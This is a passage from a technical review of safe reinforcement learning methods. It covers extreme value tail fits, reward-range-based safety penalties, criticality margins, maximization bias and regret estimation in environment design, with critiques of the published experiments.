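The methods so far fit a tail to the total losses of whole episodes. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somayaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fits a tail for every state-action pair. The agent has a critic, a neural network that predicts the distribution of future returns after an action. The paper reverses the sign of the rewards, so bad outcomes are in the upper tail as usual.

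The critic predicts ordinary quantiles up to level 0.96 and models the tail above that with a GPD whose shape ξ and scale σ depend on the state and action. Its training target is the latest reward plus a discounted draw from the distribution predicted at the next state. About 4% of these draws come from the GPD. The algorithm then trains the policy to minimize the critic's CVaR at level 0.95.

The algorithm fits the GPD to the critic's own predictions above the 0.96 quantile. The fit therefore can't reveal a kind of accident the critic has never learned about, and it extrapolates from any errors in the critic's upper quantiles. Later updates use samples from that fit as training data.

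Somayaji NS and colleagues tested this on three simulated walking robots and two navigation tasks. The walking robots risked a penalty when they ran too fast or leaned too far, and the navigating robot when it was inside marked hazards. Each risky step had a 3% or 5% chance of a penalty. The table compares their algorithm with three other risk-averse algorithms, using averages over five trained agents.

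| Task | Risky steps, tail fit | Risky steps, others | Total reward, tail fit | Total reward, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 16.6–41.3% | 1,502 | 638–1,522 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11.1–56.2% | 257 | 272–374 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 14.8–20.2% | 173 | 190–588 |
| Navigation, one hazard | 0% | 10.9–18.3% | 5.7 | 4.2–5.6 |
| Navigation, several hazards | 2.6% | 12.9–22.3% | 5.6 | 4.9–5.5 |

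The agents with a tail fit were clearly more careful, though on Hopper and Walker2d they also earned the least reward. The tests provide little evidence about catastrophes. Somayaji NS and colleagues describe a 5% penalty rate as an "extreme rare risk" in their slides, but a robot that ran too fast for a whole 1,000-step episode would incur about 50 penalties on average. The penalties also had a fixed size, so the returns had no heavy tail.

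When Somayaji NS and colleagues lowered the threshold from the 0.96 to the 0.90 quantile on HalfCheetah, the share of risky steps rose from 2.9% to 35%, but the mean of the worst 5% of returns appeared to improve from 157 to 184. They calculated this mean with the formula that the policy optimizes, which uses the critic's predictions. A team that relied on it to choose between the two agents would have picked the one that took risky steps about twelve times as often.

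In one comparison, they approximated the true return distribution by running each trained policy many times from a fixed starting state, then measured the average gap between its quantiles and the critic's. On HalfCheetah the gap was 15 for their critic and 38 to 58 for the others, and the difference between critics was even larger on the other two robots. This is evidence that their critic is better, but the measure covers the whole distribution, so the tail has little influence on it. Each critic also predicted the returns of its own policy, and a cautious policy may be easier to predict.

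### Adding a tail quantile to a cost limit

Some agents have to maximize reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit d. Many algorithms apply the limit to the expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed it often. Extreme Value policy Optimization, or EVO, adds a margin from a fitted tail. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm fits a GPD to the costs above the mean and requires that

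mean cost + a quantile of the fitted excess ≤ d

EVO also fits a GPD to unusually good rewards. When it reuses old experience, it picks each sample with probability proportional to the sum of its quantile levels under the two fits. The agent therefore trains on rare successes and rare violations more often than they occurred.

Gao and colleagues tested EVO on eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four with a speed limit. They trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds per method and set the cost limit at 25. They mainly compared EVO with four algorithms: CPO, which limits the expected cost; WCSAC, which limits a CVaR based on a normal distribution; and Saute and Simmer, which aim for no violations. EVO quickly brought the average cost below the limit and kept it there, with returns similar to CPO's on the navigation tasks. On a score that divides the average return by the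 rate of violations plus a constant, EVO came first on seven of the eight tasks. Its lead over Saute was often tiny, for example 0.233 against 0.231 on HalfCheetah.

All of these tests compared outcomes in simulation, and the true tail wasn't known in any of them. Gao and colleagues did find, though, that a GPD fit the costs better than a normal distribution. The speed-limit tasks add a cost of 1 for each step above the limit, so the total cost of a 1,000-step episode can't exceed 1,000.

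Several details suggest that EVO's success owes more to having some margin than to an accurate tail:

- The mean is a very low threshold, and the theory behind the GPD requires a high one.
- The main comparison used only 20 values for each fit. With ξ near zero, the standard error of ξ is then about 0.22, so the fit can barely tell a bounded tail from a heavy one. On one task, EVO worked well with only 10 values.
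- The quantile level is not fixed. It rises while the expected cost is above d and falls while it is below, possibly to zero. EVO therefore doesn't hold the probability of a violation at a chosen level.

Replacing the fitted margin with a constant quantile also kept costs below the limit but reduced the reward. An adaptive margin is useful even if it is based on a rough estimate of the tail.

EVO has a more serious problem in how it reuses old costs. It multiplies each cost by the ratio of new to old action probabilities, much like the weighting in the mountain car test described earlier. This correction is meant for averages and distorts the tail. For example, a cost of 10 with a ratio of 3 enters the fit as 30, even if no episode can have a cost that high.

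Gao et al. and Somayaji NS et al. also offer proofs that their fits reduce the variance of extreme quantile estimates. The proofs compare a quantile estimated from N losses with one estimated from N excesses, but if the threshold is the 0.96 quantile, N losses yield only about 0.04N excesses. For the 0.99 quantile, the formulas imply that the variance of the estimate falls by a factor of 33. After correcting for the number of excesses, it falls by about a quarter, and only if the threshold quantile is known exactly. A GPD fit can reduce variance by much more when the model is right, but these proofs don't show this because they use the error of an ordinary sample quantile.

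### Ceilings and fallbacks

Davar and colleagues, in their hedging test, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin estimate ξ by the method of moments, which Davar and colleagues found more stable than maximum likelihood. This method can't give an estimate of ξ above ½, so it can't fit the heaviest tails, even with more data. Suppose one loss in ten passes the threshold and the true ξ is 0.8. As the sample grows, the estimate of ξ approaches ½ and the fitted CVaR at level 0.999 approaches 95 scale units above the threshold, while the true CVaR is 248 units above it. At level 0.999999, the fitted excess over the threshold is about a twentieth of the true excess.

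Both algorithms discard thresholds at which the fitted ξ is too close to 1, with cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.99. The ceiling keeps moment estimates below both cutoffs, so this check never triggers. A designer who uses this method needs a different warning sign, such as a maximum likelihood estimate of ξ far above the moment estimate.

As a second safeguard, Pérez Mendoza and Godin's algorithm uses the empirical CVaR for an update if the goodness-of-fit test rejects every threshold. This safeguard protects the agent least when data are scarce, because the test rarely rejects a wrong tail model on a small sample. When the algorithm does switch, the estimated CVaR of a heavy-tailed policy will often drop, since the empirical estimate is usually too low. The drop looks like progress in a training log, so the team should record which estimate each update used.

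A biased estimate can still be good enough for training, which only requires that safer policies get lower estimates. In the example with ξ = 0.8, doubling every loss would double both the true CVaR and the fitted one, so the agent would still learn to prefer the smaller losses. But a safety margin depends on the size of the estimate, so the team should freeze the policy, run new episodes and fit the tail again without the ceiling, rather than reuse the CVaR from the training log as its margin.

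## Safety penalties and margins set from observed rewards

A designer who knows which states are dangerous can also penalize them directly, without estimating the tail of the losses. The effect of a given penalty depends on the reward range. A penalty of 10 is enormous if rewards run from 0 to 0.1 but trivial if they run from 0 to 1,000. A designer who doesn't know the range may have to estimate it from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far.

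### How large the penalty has to be

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives how large a safety penalty is sufficient in environments without randomness. (Garrett Thomas is not the Thomas whose off-policy evaluation method was described earlier.) The designer lists the states that count as violations, such as a robot lying on the ground. A state is irrecoverable if no violation has happened yet but no action can prevent one, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state.

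Suppose every unsafe action ends in a violation within H steps, whatever the agent does next. After the violation, the agent is stuck and receives −C at every step forever. Let r_min and r_max be the ends of the reward range and γ the discount factor. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on, which is worth

(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H)/(1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever. At worst it earns r_min at every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to rank higher if its worst case beats the unsafe action's best case. Solving for C gives

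C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

(The paper counts H from the irrecoverable state, which the agent reaches one step after the unsafe action. Strictly, the exponent should then be H + 1, but this makes little difference when γ is close to 1.)

With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, γ^H is about 0.904. For rewards between 0 and 1, C must exceed about 0.11. The penalty applies at every step from the violation onward, so a violation has a total discounted return of about −11.

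The condition is easier to interpret in another form:

C > −r_min + (1/γ^H − 1)(r_max − r_min)

The first term makes a violation as bad as the worst possible safe future. The second cancels whatever the agent could gain in the H steps before the violation.

The required C depends strongly on both H and γ. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves, in a similar setting, that a finite threshold penalty exists, but that it grows exponentially with the time to failure and can be extremely large for short-sighted agents. In the formula above, with rewards from 0 to 1 and H = 100, C must exceed 1.7 when γ = 0.99 and about 38,000 when γ = 0.9.

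### Filling in the observed rewards

Thomas, Luo and Ma's algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), learns neural network models of how the environment responds. It uses them to simulate runs of H steps from states the agent has visited, and trains the agent on both real and simulated steps. After each episode, it updates C by putting the smallest and largest observed rewards into the condition.

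Suppose the observed rewards run from 0 to 1, so the algorithm sets C to 0.11. The table shows what happens if the true range is wider. The last two columns give the values of the actions with C = 0.11.

| True reward range | C needed | Unsafe action worth at most | Safe action worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.11 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0 to 3 | 0.32 | 18.7 | 0 |
| −2 to 1 | 2.3 | −0.4 | −200 |

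In both of the wider ranges, an unsafe action can look better than a safe one. If the true maximum is 3, the agent may accept a violation for ten high-reward steps. If the true minimum is −2, an agent that loses 2 at every step can improve its return by falling over, because it loses only 0.11 per step while lying on the ground.

The two errors are equally large, but the wrong maximum makes C about 0.21 too small, while the wrong minimum makes it about 2.21 too small. In general, an error in r_min changes C by 1/(1 − γ^H) times as much as the same error in r_max, a factor of 10.5 here. This is because the agent can collect r_max for only H steps before the violation, whereas a safe agent could in principle receive r_min forever.

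These are worst cases. A range that is too narrow doesn't always lead to unsafe behaviour, because a single reward of −2 lowers the value of a safe action by at most 2, not 200.

The observed range is likely to be too narrow, though, because SMBPO starts with random actions and then improves its policy, so later rewards come from a different distribution. Under a fixed policy, a new reward would rarely fall outside the range of a long record, as with the sample maximum earlier. As its policy improves, a robot that learns to run will soon find higher rewards and correct r_max. An error in the minimum reward is more serious and harder to correct, because an agent that avoids low-reward states may never observe the lowest rewards.

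An outlier has the opposite effect and makes the agent more cautious than necessary. If a faulty sensor once reports a reward of −1,000, C jumps from 0.11 to about 1,106. A faulty reading of +1,000 would raise it to only about 106. C stays that high as long as the faulty reading remains in the data, so the team should check which observation set each end of the range.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the same argument to agents that learn only from old logs. It takes the smallest and largest rewards from the H steps before a violation, an even smaller sample. Ten rewards are weak evidence about the least a safe agent could earn over the hundreds of steps that follow.

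Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a classifier to predict the probability that an action leads to a violation, and subtract λ times this probability from the reward. Their lower bound on λ compares safe and unsafe runs of the same length, so it depends only on r_max − r_min, and equal errors in the two estimates affect it equally. With γ = 0.99, runs of ten steps, an initial risk near zero and their risk cutoff of 0.9, λ has to exceed about 11.6 times this difference. If observed rewards range from 0 to 1, an unseen reward of either 3 or −2 would triple the bound. The bound also assumes that the predicted risk rises linearly until the violation, which would not hold for a sudden accident.

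### How well SMBPO worked

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid. An episode ended at the first violation, which was a fall or, for Cheetah, the head touching the ground. The team removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would have implicitly penalized falling. Averaged over five runs per robot, SMBPO matched or beat the returns of several model-free safety methods with far fewer violations. A version with C = 0 learned about as quickly but fell more often. When the team fixed C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations and slower learning.

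Zhang and Guo repeated the comparison on the same four robots, with three runs each. Their method did slightly worse than SMBPO on Ant and Cheetah but better on Hopper and Humanoid. Both methods did far better than two others that adjust a penalty during training without using the reward range.

These results support penalties scaled to the reward range, but neither experiment isolated the effect of estimating that range. SMBPO's formal guarantee also doesn't cover the tested version. The guarantee requires a model whose set of predicted next states always includes the true one, and an agent that plans for the worst state in that set. The tested version averaged the models' predictions instead, because planning for the worst state worked less well and probably harmed exploration.

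Randomness is a more basic problem. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension that calls an action unsafe if the probability of an eventual violation is at least p, even with the best later behaviour. They assume that a violation occurs within H steps of an unsafe action with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty C divides by qγ^H − p and is valid only if this divisor is positive. But they also note that q can't exceed p, so the divisor is always negative. If rewards can be positive, no penalty satisfies the inequality behind the formula. With p = 10%, an action with a 9.9% risk counts as safe and one with a 10.1% risk as unsafe, and no fixed penalty can reliably rank such similar actions.

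### ROSARL and the Minmax penalty

A guarantee for random environments must account for how much risk the agent can avoid. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) does this for episodes that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the task rewards. A policy is safe in this sense if it minimizes the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

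Let D be the environment's diameter, roughly the longest expected number of steps to the end of an episode. Let κ be its controllability, the smallest difference in violation probability between a safest policy and any riskier one. A riskier policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × D in task rewards, and it raises the probability of a violation by at least κ. A one-time penalty is therefore large enough if it exceeds

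(r_max − r_min) × D/κ

With rewards from 0 to 1 and D = 100, the formula gives a penalty of 1,000 when κ = 0.1 and 100,000 when κ = 0.001. If policies can differ in risk by arbitrarily small amounts, κ is zero and the formula gives no finite penalty. D and κ only bound the Minmax penalty, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that estimating that penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

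As a shortcut, their practical algorithm keeps running minima and maxima of the rewards and of the critic's estimates of the return from each state. The penalty is the highest value minus the lowest. The follow-up, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), describes the rule in terms of state values alone. The rule adds no settings to tune and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

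Unlike a range of single rewards, state values already reflect episode length. But the rule has no term for κ, so the agent may still take small risks of a violation. Suppose a safe route returns 5, while a shortcut returns 10 but has a 1% chance of an immediate violation. The agent will take the shortcut unless the penalty exceeds 490. If the lowest recorded value is 0 and the highest is 10, the rule sets the penalty at only 10, so the agent will take the shortcut.

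The penalty can also grow through its own effect on the values. Say the highest value is 10, and the worst state the agent visits leads to a violation with probability f and to no other reward. For a penalty P, the value of that state is −fP, so the rule gives P = 10 + fP, or

P = 10/(1 − f)

This is 20 for f = 0.5 and 100 for f = 0.9. If a violation is certain, P has no stable value and rises each time the critic's estimates adjust to it. The feedback is useful because it raises the penalty in dangerous environments, but the final penalty depends partly on which bad states the agent happened to visit.

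### When errors in the values are on the safe side

Critics often overestimate values, because training favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. This makes the penalty too large if the error affects the highest value most, and too small if it mainly affects the worst states, perhaps because they were rare in the critic's training data. If the critic overestimates every state by the same amount, the errors cancel.

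A common remedy for overestimation is to train two critics and take the lower estimate, as SMBPO also does. In ROSARL, this would reduce the penalty if the two estimates differ most for the best states. Early in training, the critic may not yet assign a high value to any state, so the penalty can be small just when the agent is exploring most. Even an accurate critic estimates only the current policy's return, and the best policy's return may be higher. The next section covers how to estimate the best policy's return.

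A brief spike in the critic's output permanently raises the running maximum. If the critic outputs 10,000 for a state even once, the penalty stays at 10,000 or more for the rest of training. Replacing the maximum with a high quantile would remove the spike, but it would also exclude rare states that really are that valuable. A better precaution is to log when each extreme occurred and recheck that state with a later critic.

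### What ROSARL achieved and what large penalties cost

One test used a small grid with lava next to the starting square. With some probability, the agent slipped and made a random move instead of the one it chose. When this probability was zero, the agent learned a small penalty and took a short path to the goal. As the probability increased, it learned a larger penalty and took a longer, safer path. The failure rate still rose, which was unavoidable because the agent started next to lava.

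In a harder test from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, a robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards. The baselines included CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, two methods that limit expected cost, with the limit set to zero. All the baselines earned high returns but failed fairly often. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often and still learned to reach the goal, though its returns were lower. The reward for moving towards the goal encourages risky routes in this task, so the lower returns are partly a result of avoiding hazards.

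These experiments are good evidence that a penalty based on learned values can be practical, but they don't show that the penalty reached the Minmax level in the robot tasks, where the true level is unknown.

An excessive penalty causes problems even if it never leads to an accident. On a simple chain of states, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that too small a penalty could produce unsafe policies and too large a penalty could lengthen training. The agent may also take long detours around minor risks. Giving every violation the penalty for the worst possible one makes this problem worse, because the agent is then penalized as much for breaking a vase as for injuring a person.

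*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani et al., 2025) shows that a penalized problem can in principle approximate one with strict safety constraints as closely as desired. But the usual methods based on soft constraints give no formal guarantee for the policy they produce, as Yun, Li and Azizan point out in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their method restricts the agent's actions instead. It trains a backup policy that steers the system into a small region known to be safe, then allows only actions after which the backup can still succeed. In simulations of a wheeled vehicle and a quadrotor, it had no safety violations. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the reward range but does require the equations of motion to be known and free of randomness.

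### Margins counted in random actions

A safety margin can also measure how many mistakes an agent can make at a particular moment without its performance suffering too much. In the video game Pong, a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is far away, but it can lose a point when the ball is close. In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) proposed counting the margin in random actions. They chose random actions over those the agent rates worst because the agent may be wrong about which actions are bad.

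The full method is in Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. They define the true criticality of a step as

expected return under the policy − expected return if the next n actions are random

The safety margin is the largest number of random actions, n, such that criticality stays within a tolerance ζ for n and every smaller number. The definition includes the smaller numbers because more random actions don't always do more harm. For one Pong agent, 16 random actions often did more harm than 32.

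Measuring criticality requires many simulations, so it is too slow for use during operation. The team therefore links it to a proxy that is available immediately, the gap between the agent's ratings of its best and worst actions. They build a lookup table as follows:

1. They run an episode, pick one step and record the proxy.
2. They restore the game to that step, replace the next n actions with random ones and measure the drop in return over 459 steps. Later rewards have less than 1% of their original weight when γ = 0.99. They repeat this at least ten times, until the estimated error is small.
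3. They do this for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and for 1,000 episodes. Half of the steps are random, and the other half cover the range of proxy values more evenly.
4. For each n, they smooth the results and find the 95th percentile of criticality at each proxy value.

Suppose that at the current proxy value these percentiles are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0 for n = 1, 2, 4 and 8. A tolerance of 1 then gives a margin of 4, and a tolerance of 0.5 gives a margin of 2.

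The main test used Beamrider, a game in which the agent pilots a ship and shoots at enemies. The team trained one agent with the APE-X algorithm and another with A3C, and in 100 episodes recorded the margins shortly before the ship was destroyed.

| Agent and tolerance | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X, 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
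| APE-X, 1 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| A3C, 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| A3C, 1 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

For the A3C agent, 47% of the ship's destructions occurred when the margin was in its lowest 5%. This figure is based on the proxy, which was among its highest 5% of values just before those destructions. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent about half of the agent's failures. For APE-X, only 22% of destructions followed proxy values in the highest 5%.

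Both figures are far better than the 5% that random supervision would achieve, but they measure only detection. No human took part in the test, so it didn't show whether supervision could prevent failures. One step before the end, the ship may already be unable to recover. Four steps before, the APE-X margins were close to their average, so they gave almost no warning.

### What these margins miss

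Criticality is an average, so it can hide a rare disaster, as the ticket seller's expected return does. For example, if one of ten actions lowers the return by 5 and the others are harmless, a random action lowers it by 0.5 on average. A tolerance of 0.5 would then allow at least one random action, even though the worst action lowers the return by ten times that much. A designer who cares about the worst case could use the CVaR of the drop in return instead of its mean, but this would take many more simulations.

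The rule for when to stop simulating has a related weakness because it assumes that the drops follow a normal distribution. If 5% of random action sequences lead to a disaster and the rest change nothing, ten trials contain no disaster about 60% of the time. All ten drops are then zero, so the estimated error is also zero, and the program stops with a criticality of zero.

The 95% level is approximate too. When the team tested the percentiles on 200 held-out steps for each combination of game and agent, criticality exceeded them in at most 7% of cases for any n. But this rate is an average over all proxy values. The team estimated that each individual value had the equivalent of only 35 to 51 data points, so a nominal 95% could be 85%. They also discarded the 5% of samples with the highest proxy values because the data there were too sparse, so the lookup table may have no entry for the moments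 with the highest estimated criticality.

The definition itself fails when the policy causes the danger. In an irrecoverable state, random actions make little difference, so true criticality is near zero and the true margin looks unlimited. If the policy is about to make a fatal but avoidable mistake, random actions may even improve the outcome. The estimated margins in Beamrider fell before a loss only because the proxy tended to stay high. Grushin and colleagues considered measuring the drop from the best possible policy's return instead, which would expose avoidable mistakes, but they rejected this as impractical because finding a near-optimal policy can be intractable.

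## Estimating the maximum achievable return

To estimate the maximum achievable return, a team has to search for a policy that is close to the best one and then estimate its average return from samples. Tail fits and confidence limits help only with the second step.

### Why a fitted tail can't replace the search

Suppose a door has four buttons and opens after one particular sequence of ten presses. Opening it earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The maximum achievable return is 1, because a policy that follows the right sequence succeeds every time. An agent that presses buttons at random succeeds about once in a million episodes, so a log of 1,000 episodes almost certainly contains only zeros.

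A tail fitted to a policy's returns estimates how often the same policy would exceed its best return so far. Suppose a task returns 1 if the agent presses the correct sequence of buttons and 0 otherwise. If the sequence includes a button the agent never presses, all of its returns are zero, and even an infinite log would contain no evidence that 1 is possible.

In an environment without randomness, if a policy takes every action with positive probability, the upper endpoint of its return distribution is the maximum achievable return. But the probability of getting a return near that endpoint can be tiny, as in the door example.

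### Errors in both directions

The best return in the log underestimates the maximum achievable return when good behaviour is hard to find by chance, as with the door, and overestimates it when the return from one lucky episode is treated as the expected return. For example, if the ticket buyer from the first section wins once, its best return is 49,991, while the maximum achievable return is 10.

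Averaging many episodes per policy removes most of the noise from each estimate, but choosing the highest average introduces an upward bias. Suppose a team tests 20 policies with the same expected return, and each average has a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent and normal, the highest average exceeds the expected return by a mean of 1.87. It falls below the expected return only if all 20 averages do, which has a probability of about one in a million.

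This maximization bias grows slowly with the number of policies, from 0.56 standard errors for two to 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Running four times as many episodes of each policy halves it. The bias also shrinks when one policy is clearly the best. For two policies that differ by two standard errors, it is 0.05 standard errors.

Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, analyses the problem for any set of M independent options. If each average is unbiased, the highest average is never too low in expectation, and its bias is at most

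√((M − 1)/M × the sum of the squared standard errors)

For the 20 policies, this limit is 4.4, more than twice the bias for normal errors. The limit requires finite variances, so it does not apply when returns are as heavy-tailed as in the Pareto example.

No formula removes the bias in every case. With normal errors, the expected value of any estimate changes smoothly as the true means change, but the true maximum has a kink where one policy overtakes another, so the two can't be equal everywhere. Blumenthal and Cohen proved this for two normal distributions in 1968.

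### Remedies for maximization bias

The usual remedy is to split the data, choose the policy that performs best on one part, and estimate its expected return on the other. This estimate is unbiased for the chosen policy, but that policy may not be the best one, so on average the estimate is either equal to the maximum achievable return or below it. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits and averages the results.

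Choosing a policy with half of the episodes and measuring it with the other half can be less accurate than taking the higher average over all episodes. Suppose one of two policies is better by one standard error. The higher average then overestimates the better policy's return by 0.20 standard errors on average. Splitting the episodes leads to choosing the worse policy 31% of the time, so it underestimates that return by 0.31 standard errors on average. If the policies were equally good, splitting would be unbiased and the higher average would be 0.56 standard errors too high on average.

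Van Hasselt's simulations of internet advertisements show how much the best method depends on the problem. In one, 100,000 visitors were split evenly among 1,000 advertisements, all with a true click rate of 50%. The highest observed rate was more than 15 percentage points too high, while cross-validation was unbiased. In another, there were 300,000 visitors and the true rates were evenly spaced from 2% to 5%. The highest observed rate was the most accurate estimate when there were 30 advertisements but the least accurate when there were 3,000.

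Van Hasselt recommends computing both kinds of estimate, because they are more likely to be accurate when they agree, but he advises against averaging them. Another remedy, taking the highest of the lower confidence limits, can give an estimate that is too low and usually varies more. A Bayesian estimate depends on the prior. In van Hasselt's example of two equal coins, each tossed twice, a uniform prior gave a slightly larger bias than the plain maximum (0.158 against 0.156). *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) uses statistical tests that compare two means.

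For a safety team, the direction of the error often matters more than its size. The earlier advice to freeze the policy and run new episodes applies here too, because the new episodes serve as the second part of the data.

Maximization bias also builds up inside learning algorithms. Q-learning estimates the value of each action as the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and it uses the highest of several noisy estimates for that next value. *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) derives the resulting overestimate for deep Q-learning. Each step passes its error back to the step before, so if every maximization adds 0.1 and nothing corrects it, the values end up about 10 too high when γ = 0.99. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning applies the splitting idea by using one set of estimates to choose the next action and another to value it.

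### Regret-based training and MaxMC

Some training methods need the maximum achievable return of thousands of environments. In unsupervised environment design, a program picks the levels an agent trains on, such as mazes with different walls. Many versions favour levels where the agent's regret is high, because it still has something to learn there. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) covers the background in decision theory.

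One way to estimate the regret is to train a second agent, the antagonist, and subtract the first agent's return from the antagonist's. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes this method. The antagonist's expected return can't exceed the maximum, so the estimate tends to be too low. The level generator can also exploit differences between the agents. In a car-racing task, Jiang found that the generator often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

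A cheaper method is Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). It uses the highest return that the agent has ever achieved on a level as a stand-in for the optimum. The score is the average over an episode of

R_max − V(s)

where R_max is that highest return and V(s) is the critic's estimate of the return from state s. The earlier alternative, positive value loss, depended on the current policy for its idea of a good return. MaxMC remembers past successes even if the current policy has lost the ability to repeat them.

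MaxMC estimates the maximum achievable return on a level as the highest return the agent has achieved there, so the estimate is too low if the agent has never succeeded on a solvable level. Suppose such a level gives a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent has failed all ten of its attempts. MaxMC then estimates the maximum return as 0 instead of 1, and so underestimates regret even if the critic is exact.

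| Agent's success rate | True regret | Average MaxMC score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The score is accurate for levels that the agent solves at least half the time. The levels with the most regret get the lowest scores, so the program will rarely choose them.

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) tested agents in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocked the way to the goal. Few random mazes required the key, and agents trained with MaxMC or positive value loss did extremely badly on test mazes that required it.

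Their own score uses the critic to estimate the optimum. If the agent reaches a promising state and then makes a mistake, a better policy could have reached the same state and continued well. In an environment without randomness, the maximum achievable return is therefore at least

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(t−1) r_(t−1) + γ^t V(s_t)

for every step t of any episode, as long as V is the current policy's true value. Mead and colleagues take the highest of these numbers, over a limited number of steps. Training with this score did much better in the mazes with keys. But the critic's values are noisy, so taking the highest brings back maximization bias and can give impossible levels a high score. To prevent this, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero if the agent has never solved the level. The hardest solvable levels can then still go unnoticed.

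The critic's value estimate, the other half of the MaxMC score, can also be wrong. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the score on a simulated robot that navigates with distance sensors. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. The score correlated slightly with the success rate but not with p(1 − p), which measures how much the agent could learn from a level that it solves with probability p. Missed successes alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because the score should still fall as the agent masters a level. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic's estimates were poor because the robot could see so little of its surroundings.

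### Testing the sampled maximum against an exact solver

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much a bad estimate of the maximum achievable return worsens goal misgeneralization, a safety problem in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to that corner and ignore the cheese.

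A level is "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can lead to a poor return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. Training that only gets within ε of the highest average return can therefore produce this agent when α is at most ε.

The goal of minimax-regret training is to minimize a policy's largest regret over all levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, no matter how rare the distinguishing levels were in training.

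This guarantee assumes a program that always finds the levels with the most regret. If the program can miss the largest regret by up to η, the guarantee weakens to ε + η. Underestimating the optimum by at most η has this effect, because the chosen level's regret is still within η of the largest if the rest of the calculation is exact.

The experiments used three types of maze on a 13 × 13 grid, with episodes of up to 128 steps:

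- **Cheese in the Corner.** The mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese. In distinguishing levels, the cheese can be anywhere.
- **Cheese on a Dish.** The reward is the same, but the wrong goal is a dish. The cheese is on the dish except in distinguishing levels.
- **Keys and Chests.** The mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. An ordinary level has only 3 keys for its 10 chests. In a distinguishing level, the two numbers are swapped, so an agent that has learned to collect keys wastes time on ones it doesn't need.

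Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tested 0 and 1. They trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. They compared three methods. Domain randomization trains on random levels. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) generates random levels but trains only on a stored collection of 4,096 with high estimated regret. ACCEL does the same and also makes random edits to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

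PLR and ACCEL each ran with two estimates of regret. Both estimates subtracted the agent's latest average return on a level from the maximum achievable return. One approximated that maximum with the highest return so far on the level, as MaxMC does, and the other computed it with an exact solver.

For the cheese mazes, the solver finds the shortest path. If that path has d steps, the maximum achievable return is γ^(d−1), with γ = 0.999. Keys and Chests is harder because the best order depends on the layout. At most three chests can be opened, so the solver lists all 21,600 ways to choose and order three keys and three chests so that a key is always available for the next chest. It adds up the shortest distances along each sequence and keeps the highest return.

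The table shows the share of distinguishing levels at which agents learned the right goal.

| Environment | Domain randomization | Sampled maximum | ACCEL with exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | 1% was enough | every share above zero |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | less than randomization needed | every share above zero |
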